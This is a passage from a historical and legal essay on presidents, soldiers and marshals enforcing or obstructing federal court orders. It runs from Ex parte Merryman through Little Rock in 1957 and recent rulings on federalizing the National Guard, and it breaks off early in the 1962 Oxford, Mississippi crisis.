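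Taney had the better argument from the text and the precedents. Even the general's brother, John Cadwalader, a federal judge in Philadelphia, privately agreed that only Congress could suspend the writ. He thought the general should have told Taney that he was holding Merryman as a prisoner of war. In 1862 the District Court for the Northern District of New York reached the same conclusion about suspension in *Ex parte Benedict*. Lincoln's strongest point was that Congress was not in session in April, although he had chosen the July date for its return himself. The argument lost force once Congress met. That summer Congress passed a statute approving his military orders in general terms but took no direct action on habeas corpus.

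Taney had not always been so protective of judges who issued the writ. In New Orleans, at the end of the War of 1812, General Andrew Jackson jailed a federal judge, Dominick Hall, who intended to issue a writ for a man Jackson was holding under martial law. Hall later fined Jackson $1,000. In 1843 Taney wrote to Jackson that people would be amazed that anyone had ever defended Hall's conduct. The letter helps explain why Lincoln's supporters saw Taney's 1861 opinion as political, though it does not weaken his reasoning.

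### Whether anyone defied the court

The usual account is that Taney ordered Merryman's release and Lincoln ignored him. Tillman, who teaches at Maynooth University in Ireland, quotes dozens of judges and scholars who say so. Amy Coney Barrett, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 2008 that Taney had "ordered Merryman freed" and that Lincoln did not comply. Popular versions add other errors. According to the National Park Service's *The Writ of Habeus Corpus*, Cadwalader had the writ refused at the gate. But the marshal had served the writ on him on Sunday and failed only to serve the attachment.

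Tillman's main reply is that Taney never ordered Merryman's release, and the Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte Merryman* confirms this. Taney wrote that the prisoner was entitled to immediate freedom but commanded nobody to free him, so the case ended with no release order to obey. His closing order told the clerk to file the papers and send a copy to the president, who would then "determine what measures he will take" to make people respect the court's process.

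Lincoln was also not a party to the case. Cadwalader was the only defendant, and nobody served papers on the president. Tillman finds no sign that Lincoln knew of the case before May 30, two days after the hearings ended, when the federal prosecutor for Maryland came to consult him. Critics also say Lincoln should have appealed to the full Supreme Court, but Tillman answers that Taney ultimately ordered nothing against Cadwalader, so the general had technically won, and a winning party cannot appeal.

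Tillman is persuasive on these points. Emerging Civil War's *Ex parte Merryman Revisited* (2026) repeats several of them and adds that Taney's ruling lacked the weight of a Supreme Court decision. It is unclear in what capacity he sat. The printed report of *Ex parte Merryman* carries the name of the Circuit Court for the District of Maryland, but its summary describes the chief justice as "sitting at chambers", meaning alone and outside a regular session. Ragsdale thinks Taney presented himself as chief justice as far as he could without invoking the Supreme Court, which he knew had no jurisdiction. The Judiciary Act of 1789 let him issue the writ in either capacity, though some scholars doubt that Congress could give a single justice that power.

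Tillman's defense of Cadwalader is weaker. He points out that jailers seldom attend such hearings in person and that sending Colonel Lee was normal. Taney had heard only Merryman's side when he issued the writ, and he gave the general less than a day to prepare an answer during a war. Cadwalader could have believed in good faith that Taney would excuse him after hearing about the president's order. Taney said he issued the attachment because the detention was unlawful "upon the face of the return", meaning the general's written answer. Tillman infers that a sound defense would have cleared Cadwalader of contempt as well.

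These are good reasons for a light punishment, but Cadwalader still disobeyed the court rather than merely declining to help it. The writ was an order that named him and reached him, and he did not comply. Tillman accepts that officials must obey an order issued after hearing one side. He argues that producing the prisoner would have conceded the point in dispute, which was whether the president's suspension freed Cadwalader from producing anyone. But Cadwalader could have brought Merryman to court under guard and still argued that the president's order let the Army keep him.

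The attachment never reached Cadwalader, so he did not disobey it. Whoever kept the marshal out obstructed the court, but nobody knows who that was. Tillman looked for evidence that Cadwalader gave the instruction and found none. Tillman does not know where the general was that morning, who took the marshal's card or why nobody answered it. The fort's commander appears to have been Major W. W. Morris, who had refused to obey a writ addressed to him two weeks earlier. The guard at the gate and the messenger kept the attachment from being served, and their names are lost.

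On Tuesday, the day of the marshal's report, Assistant Adjutant-General E. D. Townsend wrote to Cadwalader from Army headquarters in Washington on General Scott's instructions, citing authority from the president. He told Cadwalader to "most respectfully decline for the time to produce the prisoners" in answer to writs "by whomsoever issued", and to promise to respond once the troubles were over. Tillman objects that nobody has shown that the letter arrived before the marshal did, and that the marshal did not receive a polite refusal. He also argues that the letter shows only how Scott understood Lincoln's order, which did not say what an officer should do if a court ruled against the suspension.

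That is a fair objection to using the letter as proof of what happened at the gate. But the letter makes it hard to treat the general's conduct as one officer's hurried decision. By Tuesday the commanding general was telling him to refuse every such writ, and in July the attorney general defended refusals of that kind in principle. Tillman calls the Army's reading of Lincoln's order "maximalist". Lincoln had five weeks to correct that reading between the prosecutor's visit and his message to Congress. In the message he described the power he had given Scott as one to arrest and detain people "without resort to the ordinary processes and forms of law", which gives little sign that he thought the Army had misread him.

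Like Jackson, Lincoln disobeyed no court order, because none was addressed to him. But Worcester's jailers worked for Georgia, while Cadwalader answered to Lincoln, who could have had Merryman brought to court by sending Scott a brief order. After the clerk mailed Taney's papers, Lincoln was declining to help a court against his own officer, who was relying on powers Lincoln had given him. Still, Tillman is right that it is wrong to describe this as defiance of a release order.

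The charge of defiance is also weak because Taney stopped giving orders. Tillman says that Cadwalader's defiance, if it can be called that, lasted one day, because Taney closed the case on Tuesday and left the general no order to obey. The Army still kept Merryman at the fort for several more weeks. Ragsdale observes that Taney took the chance to rebuke the president while avoiding any order he could not enforce. A judge who expects the Army to refuse can protect the court from open defeat this way, but the prisoner stays in custody.

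### Other writs in the same war

Before Merryman's arrest, Major Morris had already refused a writ from the federal district court in Baltimore. On May 14 he wrote to the judge, William Giles, to explain why he could not comply. One reason he gave was that Marylanders had shown such a "ferocious spirit" toward the Army that he was very unwilling to appear in public in Baltimore without protection. Giles later sat beside Taney at the start of the Merryman hearings, and the general's answer probably did not completely surprise him.

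In St. Louis, also in May, the Army avoided a confrontation at the gate by moving the prisoner. Soldiers had captured a Missouri militia company that was preparing to attack a federal arsenal, and one of its captains, Emmett McDonald, refused to promise not to fight the Union. Judge Samuel Treat issued a writ to General William Harney, but Harney had already sent McDonald to Illinois, outside Treat's jurisdiction, when he received it. Harney wrote to Treat that the crisis compelled him to follow a "higher law" and that he would not have released McDonald anyway. Treat could only file a long opinion defending his court's authority. The House then passed a Missouri congressman's bill to abolish Treat's judgeship, but it failed in the Senate.

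In Washington that autumn, the circuit court issued an attachment against a military officer in Murphy v. Porter, and executive officials told a deputy marshal not to serve it. The marshals' double position decided the outcome here. In an article describing the episode, Tillman does not say that Lincoln gave the instruction.

Murphy v. Porter also bears on the Merryman dispute. Tillman argues that a president who wanted to shield Cadwalader would have told the marshal to stay home or dismissed him, and that Lincoln's failure to do so counts in Lincoln's favor. That argument fits badly with Tillman's other claim, that Lincoln did not know about the case while it was going on. Murphy v. Porter shows that officials who knew about an attachment were willing to take the easier course Tillman describes. Unless they acted without Lincoln's approval, the case also qualifies Parrillo's finding that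 presidents have not told marshals to leave contempt orders unenforced.

In 1862 the War Department went further and ordered marshals to side with the Army. After one order directed a marshal to resist the courts, David Smalley, a federal judge in Vermont, wrote that "a more flagrant disregard" of the Constitution was hard to imagine, though he blamed the department and not the president.

Other judges treated Taney's restraint as an example. In 1861 Judge Samuel Betts in New York declined to act on a writ, saying it would be improper for him to oppose the chief justice. In 1863 Wisconsin's chief justice, Luther Dixon, found that a general had shown no good reason for holding a prisoner. He still withheld the attachment, citing the practice of other judges and the risk that serving it would lead to "most unfortunate collisions".

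### The indictment, the lawsuit and the Act of 1863

The Army allowed Merryman visits from family and friends at Fort McHenry and eventually handed him over to the civil authorities. A federal grand jury indicted him for treason on July 10, 1861, charging that he had conspired with more than 500 people, helped destroy six railroad bridges, and cut a telegraph line. He went home a few days later, after he and his supporters posted $40,000 in bail. Taney had said in May that the Army should have left the matter to a prosecutor and a court. The government now did that, though nothing shows that his opinion persuaded anyone.

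Merryman never stood trial, partly because Taney, who had been unable to free him from the fort, could still delay his prosecution. Taney postponed all the Maryland treason cases in November 1861 and missed both court sessions in 1862 through illness. He told Giles not to hear the cases alone, because treason carried the death penalty. The court dismissed the indictments in May 1863, and a grand jury brought similar charges against Merryman that July. Andrew Ridgely, the lawyer who had offered to lead a posse to the fort, dropped those charges in 1867 as the new federal prosecutor for Maryland.

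Merryman also sued Cadwalader for false imprisonment. Unlike contempt, a lawsuit could threaten an officer even if a marshal could not get past the guard. A jury could order him to pay damages personally long after the fighting had moved elsewhere. According to the law professor Daniel Farber, courts at the time did not excuse an officer who had made an illegal arrest in good faith. Congress often reimbursed officers who lost such suits, but an officer making an arrest could not count on it. Nathan Hall, the judge in the Benedict case, warned in 1862 that marshals and others who carried out unlawful arrests were liable for damages and perhaps for criminal punishment. The historian Jonathan White sees the need to protect officials from these suits as the broader significance of Merryman's case.

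Congress provided that protection in the Habeas Corpus Act of March 1863. The act authorized the president to suspend the writ for the rest of the war whenever "in his judgment, the public safety may require it". The Federal Judicial Center describes this as Congress ratifying Lincoln's position. Taney's supporters could answer that Congress would not have needed to grant a power the president already had, and the act's wording does not settle which reading is right. By then the Army had made thousands of arrests, and Lincoln had extended the suspension nationwide for people who resisted the draft.

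The act also limited detention. The secretaries of state and war had to give federal judges the names of prisoners held in their districts, and prisoners whom the next grand jury did not indict were to go free. The act's protection for officers reached back to the beginning of the war and covered suits in state and federal courts over arrests made under the president's authority. An officer in Cadwalader's position now had little to fear from a jury. Merryman's suit against him ended unsuccessfully in 1864.

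## Little Rock (1957): the same soldiers under two commanders

In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school board to begin integrating it. Three weeks later President Dwight Eisenhower took command of the Guard away from Faubus and ordered it to protect the students. He also sent about a thousand paratroopers. Neither Jackson nor Lincoln had used soldiers to enforce a federal court's ruling. Eisenhower's decision got the students into class, but Faubus still closed the city's high schools a year later.

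### An order the school board was willing to obey

In Brown v. Board of Education (1954), the Supreme Court held that segregated public schools violate the Constitution. Within days the Little Rock school board said it would comply. Its superintendent, Virgil Blossom, drew up a plan that began with a single high school, and the board approved it unanimously, according to the National Archives' *Executive Order 10730*. The NAACP sued in 1956 after Little Rock schools turned away 27 Black students. The federal trial court upheld Blossom's gradual plan, and an appeals court agreed. But the trial court kept the case open to make sure the board carried out its plan, so the plan became a court order.

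The Little Rock school board was ready to obey the court, unlike those who received the orders in the Worcester and Merryman cases. The resistance came from people outside the lawsuit. Late in August a segregationist group, the Mothers' League of Central High School, persuaded a state court to forbid integrating the school, partly on Faubus's testimony that integration would lead to violence. Ronald Davies, the federal judge then handling the case, set aside the state court's order and prohibited interference with the integration plan.

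Faubus had a reputation as a moderate, but he wanted a third term and segregationists were pressing him. He also had reason to think Washington would leave him alone. In 1956, after a federal court had ordered the high school in Mansfield, Texas, to admit Black students, the state's governor sent Texas Rangers there. Their orders were to transfer out anyone whose attendance might provoke violence, which could only mean the Black students. Eisenhower declined to intervene, and in July 1957 he said he could not imagine any circumstances in which he would send troops to enforce a federal court's orders. When Faubus asked a Justice Department official that August what the government would do if violence broke out, the official showed little interest in stepping in.

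### The Guard under Faubus

On Monday, September 2, the day before classes began, Faubus proclaimed an imminent danger of riot. He told Major General Sherman Clinger, who commanded the Arkansas National Guard, to have a force at Central High by nine that evening. By the next morning 270 guardsmen surrounded the building. They came from fourteen units in and around Little Rock and carried unloaded rifles, with ammunition close by.

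At first the Guard's stated job was to prevent disorder. The school board asked the nine students to stay home and asked Davies what to do, and on Tuesday he told the board to go ahead at once. Late that day Faubus changed the Guard's orders, placing the white schools "off limits to colored students", although nobody had reported a racial incident in the city. The same soldiers, in the same positions, were now blocking a federal court order.

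On Wednesday eight of the students arrived with an escort of ministers. The ninth, fifteen-year-old Elizabeth Eckford, had not heard about the arrangement and came alone. She walked a block through some 300 shouting people and tried several times to pass the line of guardsmen, who turned her away. A caption in Southern School News' *U. S. Troops Sent to Little Rock; Three Districts Desegregate* (1957) describes the soldiers as acting "under direct orders". The city's mayor, Woodrow Mann, might have sent his police to bring the students in, but he said they had no authority to cross the Guard's lines.

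The accounts of those days include no guardsman who refused to block the students. That is weak evidence that nobody objected, since a soldier who called in sick or traded a shift to avoid the duty would have left little trace. Open refusal would have been difficult. The order came from the governor through the normal chain of command, he had given a public reason for it, and it required a man only to stand in line and not step aside.

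Davies moved slowly over the next two weeks. The school board asked him to postpone integration and privately asked for U.S. marshals in case he refused. He denied the postponement on September 7 but did nothing about the marshals. He had asked the local federal prosecutor to find out who was interfering with his order, and FBI agents filled the city's hotels. A Justice Department official summed up their findings by calling the governor's action "a hoax perpetrated for political reasons", since Faubus had never had real evidence that violence was coming. Davies then brought the federal government into the case. The prosecutor served papers on Faubus, Clinger and the commander at the school, Lieutenant Colonel Marion Johnson, and Davies set a hearing for September 20.

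Time magazine reported that, besides going to court over contempt, Washington could stop recognizing the Arkansas Guard as part of the national military establishment. The state would then lose $5.5 million a year and its federally issued weapons and uniforms. Washington could also call the guardsmen into federal service, either to disperse them or to have them protect the students.

Eisenhower preferred persuasion. He met Faubus at Newport, Rhode Island, on September 14 and suggested that the Guard could stay at the school if it let the students in. Faubus seemed to agree but did not change the Guard's orders. On September 20 Davies issued an injunction forbidding Faubus, Clinger and Johnson to obstruct integration further, and Faubus withdrew the Guard.

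In the National Archives account, Faubus withdrew the troops after he returned from Newport. The account omits the injunction, and with it the one moment when the governor obeyed a federal judge. The injunction named him and told him what to stop doing, but it did not require him to protect anybody. Changing the Guard's orders, as Eisenhower had proposed, would have given the students 270 protectors. Instead, Faubus removed the soldiers altogether, which complied with the injunction but left the students' protection to the city police. He then said on television that he hoped the Black families would not press their rights until they could do so peacefully.

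### The police, the mob and the mayor

Blossom spent the weekend trying to get marshals from the Justice Department and failed. On Monday, September 23, city police waited at the school behind barricades as a crowd grew to about a thousand. When several Black reporters arrived, members of the crowd attacked two of them, and during the fight the police slipped the nine students into the building. Through the morning the police held the crowd back with billy clubs. One officer refused to go on and turned in his badge. It was the clearest individual refusal of the crisis, and it came from the side carrying out the court's order. Shortly after noon, hearing rumors of what the crowd planned to do to the students, officials sent them home after three classes.

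That day Eisenhower, still at Newport, issued a proclamation ordering the obstruction to end. On Tuesday morning the students stayed away while Mayor Mann telephoned the White House for troops. A presidential aide told him to draft a telegram and wait for a signal to send it. Mann read his draft over the telephone, accepted a few changes and sent it at 9:15. In it he described an armed mob that the police could not disperse. This was considerably exaggerated, since by then the police had set up barricades and arrested nine people at the school, two of whom had weapons.

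The telegram was politically useful but had no legal standing, and Eisenhower later wrote that he had made up his mind before it came. The National Guard's *Federalization of Guard up to 2025* says that he first sent marshals in response to the appeal from Little Rock. Mann and a local congressman did ask for marshals, but the Justice Department had not recommended using them, because they were not trained for riot duty.

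The city police continued to do part of the job. On Tuesday evening their chief, Marvin Potts, promised to keep order in the city, but he refused to have his men escort the students, help the Army guard the school or patrol its corridors.

### The statutes behind the proclamation and the order

Eisenhower based both documents on statutes in Chapter 15 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, now usually called the Insurrection Act. Congress wrote the statutes at different times, and they apply under different conditions.

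| Section in 1957 | Origin | What the section provides | Section today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | Acts of 1795 and 1807 | The president may send troops against an insurrection if the state's legislature, or its governor when the legislature cannot meet, asks for help | 251 |
| 332 | Act of July 1861 | The president may act on his own initiative when unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through ordinary judicial proceedings | 252 |
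| 333 | Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 | The president is to act when obstruction deprives people of constitutional rights and the state does not protect them | 253 |
| 334 | Acts of 1795 and 1861 | Before using troops, the president must order the people obstructing the law to disperse | 254 |

Mann's telegram could not have satisfied section 331, which requires a request from a state's governor or legislature, because Mann was a mayor. Eisenhower relied on the other three sections, which require no request. *Proclamation 3204* (Eisenhower, 1957) follows their wording closely. It states that people in Arkansas had made it impracticable to enforce the law "by the ordinary course of judicial proceedings", which is the test in section 332, and that the obstruction denied equal protection of the laws, which invokes section 333. As section 334 requires, it also commands everyone engaged in the obstruction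 to stop and disperse.

The crowd came back the next morning, and Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10730 on September 24, finding that the obstruction was continuing. The order directed the secretary of defense to bring any or all of the Arkansas Army and Air National Guard into federal service and authorized him to use whatever regular forces he thought necessary. The troops had the narrow mission of enforcing one federal trial court's orders about attendance at one city's public schools.

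Eisenhower's opponents raised several legal objections, one of which cited the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. The act forbids anyone to use the Army to execute the laws unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Congress passed it because marshals in the South after the Civil War had often summoned soldiers to help them, much as they might summon civilians. Since then, marshals who meet resistance have not been able to ask the nearest garrison for help, and a court that needs soldiers has had to get them through the president. Attorney General Herbert Brownell answered that sections 332 and 333 gave the express permission the act requires, and he was right about the text.

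Segregationists also argued that Congress had taken away the president's power to enforce court orders with troops, because the Civil Rights Act of 1957 had just repealed an old statute that let him use the armed forces to help carry out judicial process. But the repeal did not touch the Chapter 15 statutes, and Eisenhower's advisers had told him before he signed the act that he did not need the repealed statute.

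Some critics also doubted that a court order was a "law" that the president had to execute. Taney had claimed in Merryman that the president had a duty to help a court that met resistance too strong for it, and Eisenhower, without citing Taney, acted on the same view. He told Senator Richard Russell of Georgia, who had compared the soldiers to Hitler's storm troopers, that his office required him to carry out the decisions of a federal court. A white mother sued to remove the troops, but Davies dismissed her case and an appeals court affirmed, holding that Congress had given the trial courts no jurisdiction over such suits. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether Eisenhower had used the statutes correctly.

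### Why Eisenhower sent paratroopers

The Army had begun planning in secret soon after Faubus called out the Guard. Its planners expected that if the president stepped in, the Guard would do most of the work, with regular soldiers in reserve. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, wanted to use the Guard first.

The planners were unsure of the Guard's loyalty. In mid-September Taylor ordered a survey of opinion within it, which led to an estimate that 80 percent of guardsmen would answer a federal call if they did not have to enforce the court's order, 75 percent if they did, and 65 percent if they had to oppose other state forces such as the police. Having to enforce the order lowered the estimate by only five points, and one guardsman in five might not come even without that duty. The men seemed more reluctant to confront other Arkansans in uniform than to protect Black students.

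Even 65 percent of about 10,000 men would have been far more than the Army needed at one school. But the Army could not know which men would fail to appear, or whether those who came would hesitate once they got there. Federal action was a last resort and had to succeed. Eisenhower was also unwilling to use guardsmen from Little Rock itself, because he did not want to send "brother against brother". The 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, a little more than two hours away by air, had its own airfield and trained soldiers already on alert.

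The Army planned to fly in about 1,000 men, and the National Archives gives the same figure. Roos, writing for the History Channel's website, gives 1,200. The force was most of the 1st Airborne Battle Group of the 327th Infantry, with some support troops from the division. The airlift took less than ten hours from the first alert. The battle group had 114 Black enlisted men. Before the operation, its commanders had orders to reduce that number discreetly and to keep Black infantrymen away from the public, so most of them stood guard at a camp north of the city while white soldiers enforced integration.

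Eisenhower federalized the entire Arkansas Guard, including units he did not mean to use, so that Faubus would have no soldiers left to command. No president had called up state troops in peacetime since 1867. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that presidents did not use powers of this kind from the end of Reconstruction until the 1950s.

### The Guard under Eisenhower

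The call went first to the lieutenant governor, because Faubus was on his way home from a governors' conference. The lieutenant governor left the matter to Faubus, who refused to act. The Army had foreseen this and had told its commander in Little Rock to summon the Guard himself if state officials would not. He did not have to, because General Clinger, after some hesitation, issued the order and assembled his men by radio, television and telephone. Four days earlier, Davies had enjoined Clinger from using the Guard to obstruct the court.

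The Guard's summary lists 9,873 men called into service. The Army ordered 1,586 of them to Camp Robinson, near the city, and 1,240 reported at once. Army planners had expected that number after allowing for administrative losses and for men who lived more than a hundred miles away, so the absences do not show that anyone stayed home in protest. Robert Coakley, an Army historian who had access to the staff running the operation, concluded that no guardsman legally required to report stayed away because he opposed the purpose of the call. Some of those who reported sympathized with the segregationists.

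On Wednesday, September 25, twenty-two paratroopers walked the nine students up to the front entrance while others with fixed bayonets held the crowd away. Soldiers slightly injured two people, one with a rifle butt and the other with a bayonet. Roos writes that the guardsmen who had blocked the students escorted them to class that morning, but the paratroopers did that, and the guardsmen took part later. The Guard and its general served under both commanders, but it is unclear how many individual soldiers did. Faubus had used men from units in and around Little Rock, while the Army drew mainly on two battalions of the 153d Infantry, some of whose men came from far away.

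The guardsmen's obedience did not guarantee the students much protection. On October 1 the Army handed security inside the school to the Guard. Thirty or more white students tried to keep the Black students out that morning and scattered only when soldiers left their jeeps and came toward the steps. Shoving, kicking and tripping went on all day, and the guardsmen mostly left the teachers to deal with it. On October 2 the Guard assigned two escorts to each Black student, but on October 3 the paratroopers took over inside the school again. The poor start was not entirely the Guard's fault, since its officers had been left out of the planning, which they resented, and teachers had asked the guardsmen to stay in the background. Melba Pattillo Beals, one of the nine, later remembered the guardsmen as unprofessional and generally of little help. Coakley praised them for carrying out their tasks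 faithfully. Both could be right, since the guardsmen could have followed every order and still done little to protect the students.

The last paratroopers left on November 27, and a shrinking force of guardsmen stayed until May 29, 1958. In September 1958 the Justice Department drafted a notice telling members of the Arkansas Guard that Davies's injunction was still in force and that depriving people of their constitutional rights was a crime. It added that disobeying a governor's order to do so was not a court-martial offense, because the order would be illegal. Army officers apparently thought the notice would only cause more trouble, and the department dropped it. The guardsmen who stopped Eckford in September 1957 had received no such notice, and it might have mattered to some of them.

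### General Walker

Major General Edwin Walker was in charge on the ground. A Texan who had served in the Second World War and Korea, he had taken over the Army's small Arkansas district that August. He told an assembly of Central High students that they had nothing to fear from the soldiers, who would remove anyone who interfered. Blossom respected him. Faubus once addressed him in a letter as the commander of "Occupation Troops", but conceded years later that Walker had done an effective job.

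Walker seems to have disliked the assignment intensely. Harry Ashmore, editor of the Arkansas Gazette, recalled sharing a table with him at a Little Rock club during the operation. Walker gave Ashmore tracts about a Communist conspiracy that supposedly controlled the American government. He said that "they" had been plotting against him since his days at West Point, and that his posting now obliged him to help the Communists in their campaign against segregation. The story rests on Ashmore's memory, and his newspaper favored integration. Ashmore also recalled warning a senior officer in Washington, who told him that the Army already knew about the problem and so had a public affairs officer do the talking.

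The Army had also limited how much depended on Walker. Taylor had removed the usual intermediate headquarters, so Walker reported directly to him. A general from the Pentagon acted as Taylor's representative in Little Rock. An Army lawyer drafted the speech to the students, and after the trouble in early October Walker could not change the arrangements at the school without approval from Washington. Walker did press for faster withdrawals, and his opinions may make his motives suspect. But other officers in Little Rock and Washington also wanted their soldiers back, and he argued plausibly that the school authorities would never take responsibility while troops remained.

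No record of the operation shows Walker disobeying an order or quietly weakening one. He carried out the mission for eight months even though he thought it served the country's enemies. His obedience helped the court in 1957, but it counts against the idea that officials will reliably block orders they think are wrong.

### What the soldiers could not do

The troops got the students into the school but could not stop the harassment inside. White students pushed the Black students down stairs and taunted them through the winter, and the school had 43 bomb scares, at least one involving real dynamite. When the school expelled one of the nine, Minnijean Brown, for retaliating, segregationists printed cards celebrating that there were eight to go. The other eight finished the year, and Ernest Green, the only senior, graduated in May.

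Members of the mob faced almost no punishment. Justice Department officials agreed in October 1957 that prosecutions would only rally support for Faubus. The local federal prosecutor still tried to charge several ringleaders, but the cases never reached court. A city judge freed thirteen white defendants charged with violence. The police therefore came to see arrests as futile, and the Guard was left to keep order at the school.

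The school board then asked to delay integration by two and a half years. Judge Harry Lemley granted the delay in June 1958, reasoning that troops could not reduce racial tension or create a climate suited to education. The appeals court reversed him in August but suspended its ruling three days later, so the delay stayed in effect while the NAACP went to the Supreme Court. The justices met in a special session to hear the case, Cooper v. Aaron, and ruled unanimously on September 12 that integration had to go ahead.

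The board had acted in good faith, and its schools had suffered real disruption. The Court answered that state officials had caused the disruption, and that a state could not postpone the students' rights because of disorder it had created. Faubus and the Arkansas legislature also claimed that Brown did not bind them because Arkansas had not been a party to it. The Court went further than the case required and replied that its reading of the Fourteenth Amendment in Brown was "the supreme law of the land" and bound officials in every state.

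That claim remains controversial. In 1986 Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's attorney general, argued that a Supreme Court decision binds only the parties to the case and does not become supreme law, because the Constitution is the law and the Court only interprets it. The distinction has some force, and Jackson had relied on a similar one when he vetoed the national bank. But in Arkansas it would have required a separate lawsuit against every school district, and each suit could have met the same obstruction. Meese's reading also does not justify resisting a court's judgment, and by 1958 Little Rock's schools had been under one for two years.

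Faubus, who had just won the Democratic nomination for a third term, called the legislature into special session and used its new laws to close all of Little Rock's senior high schools. Soldiers could not prevent this, and the court order to admit Black students to Central High on the same terms as white students was of little use while the school was closed to everyone. Eisenhower had predicted the problem before the crisis, telling Republican leaders that soldiers could not keep state authorities from closing the schools to children of both races.

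The high schools stayed closed through the 1958–59 school year, and many students, Black and white, had to go elsewhere. The schools reopened in August 1959 and were integrated. The military operation had cost the armed services an estimated $5.3 million.

### The law on federalizing the Guard in 2026

Kennedy used the same statutes in Mississippi in 1962 and Alabama in 1963, and they remain in force in substance as sections 252 to 254 of Title 10. In 2025 President Donald Trump relied on a different provision, section 12406, to take command of state guardsmen against governors' wishes. It covers invasion, rebellion, and cases in which the president cannot carry out federal law with the "regular forces." In 1957, planners worked from a nearly identical list when deciding how to call up the Arkansas Guard.

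In October 2025 Trump federalized 300 Illinois guardsmen to protect immigration officers in and around Chicago, and a federal judge blocked the move. On December 23, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to lift the block on deployment in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). The vote was 6–3, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025).

The Court reasoned that "regular forces" probably means the military, not civilian officers such as immigration agents. A president can be unable to execute the laws with the military only where the military may lawfully execute them, and the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids the military from doing so. He therefore probably has to identify an exception to the act before using section 12406, and the government had not identified one. The ruling was preliminary, and the Court left open how far judges may review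 a president's findings.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried about the consequences of the reasoning. If a mob threatened to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia while the Army was too far away to help, he thought, the president presumably still could not call up the Guard under section 12406. He also noted that the order did not address the Insurrection Act. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, objected that Illinois had given up the argument about "regular forces" in the lower courts and that the Court had revived it on its own.

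This ruling would not have restricted Eisenhower, because he invoked sections 332 and 333, which permit a president to use both the Guard and the regular Army. It restricts a president who takes over the Guard without invoking the Insurrection Act, as the administration's lawyers had claimed he could (Los Angeles Times, *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard*, 2026).

On October 23, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the Supreme Court's reading to the 4,000 guardsmen Trump had federalized in Los Angeles in June 2025. It held, by two votes to one, that he had probably acted illegally. The majority rejected his claim that there was a rebellion as outside the "range of honest judgment", according to Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. The dissenting judge thought the court should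 not have ruled at all, because the administration had wanted to drop its appeal. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, notes that the decision had little immediate effect, since the troops had left months earlier. He thinks it matters because it allows the president only limited deference.

It is still unsettled how much deference courts would give a president under the Insurrection Act itself. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, argues that a court must work through the statute's history before deciding this. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, would replace the various laws on using troops at home with a single law that sets enforceable limits and provides for judicial review.

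## Mississippi (1962) and Alabama (1963): a riot and a rehearsed standoff

In September 1962 Governor Ross Barnett of Mississippi defied federal court orders by keeping James Meredith, a Black military veteran, out of the state university at Oxford. When marshals brought Meredith to the campus, a riot broke out, and two people died before enough soldiers arrived to stop it. In June 1963 Governor George Wallace stood in a doorway at the University of Alabama to keep out two Black students. He left that afternoon when a National Guard general asked him to, and no one was hurt. Both governors had negotiated with President John F. Kennedy's administration beforehand, so negotiation alone does not explain the difference. By 1963 federal officials had learned from Oxford how much they needed to settle in advance.

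### Barnett's secret bargain

The Supreme Court had sided with Meredith, but Barnett had told a statewide television audience that "no school will be integrated in Mississippi while I am your governor", according to the U.S. Marshals Service. On September 20 he personally turned Meredith away, and again five days later at the university trustees' offices in Jackson. The next day the lieutenant governor, Paul Johnson, blocked the campus with a large group of state lawmen. On September 27 Attorney General Robert Kennedy told the marshals escorting Meredith to turn back because the mood in Oxford had become too threatening.

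Meanwhile, Barnett was bargaining with Robert Kennedy by telephone. He offered to step aside if about thirty marshals drew their revolvers, so that he could claim to have yielded to overwhelming odds, and Kennedy briefly agreed. Scheips (2005), in *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1945–1992*, the Army's official history, describes the offer as absurd. On Sunday, September 30, Barnett proposed a larger version, in which a military escort would draw its weapons on him and a line of unarmed highway patrolmen. This time Robert Kennedy refused and threatened to have the president reveal the earlier bargaining on television that evening.

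Barnett gave in and suggested that the government bring Meredith to the campus that day, before the president spoke. He promised that the state police would help. In return, he could announce that he had given way to superior force and could keep fighting in court. The two men never settled how Barnett would keep the peace if trouble started.

Jack Greenberg, who headed the NAACP's Legal Defense Fund, thought the bargaining was foolish. He expected Mississippi officials to break any agreement and believed that a real show of force at the start would have worked better. Meredith wrote that the prospect of a deal was his "greatest uncertainty".

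The president had already signed a proclamation and an executive order at one minute past midnight that Sunday, under the statutes Eisenhower had used at Little Rock. Unlike Eisenhower, he signed the two more or less together, so the order declared that people had ignored a command he had only just given in the proclamation. The order allowed him to federalize the state's Guard, and according to the Mississippi National Guard's *1962*, all of it entered federal service that day.

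More than 92 percent of the nearly 11,000 guardsmen reported, and the state's adjutant general said that nobody had willfully refused. The senior Army Guard commander, Claude Clayton, asked the Army to reconsider his position because he was a federal judge in civilian life, and any rioters arrested at Oxford would come before his court. The Army released him the same day.

### The night of September 30

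Many of the people who had to carry out the bargain did not know about it. Barnett had evidently told the head of the state police, Colonel Thomas Birdsong, to cooperate. But he had also sent a delegation led by State Senator George Yarbrough, whose members apparently thought they were there to block Meredith again. The university had hired extra police for Monday and learned only just before four on Sunday afternoon that Meredith was coming a day early. General Creighton Abrams, who represented the Army's chief of staff, found out when one of his officers went out for food and heard it on the news.

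Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, took charge in the Lyceum, the university's main administration building. Scheips cites a count of 536 federal officers at Oxford. Only 125 were regular deputy marshals, while 300 border patrolmen and 97 prison guards had been sworn in as special deputies. About 300 officers formed a ring around the Lyceum. Their superiors had told them it was a drill, and some had come in business suits or T-shirts. Meredith arrived at about 5:30 and went to a dormitory, Baxter Hall, while the crowd gathered at the Lyceum.

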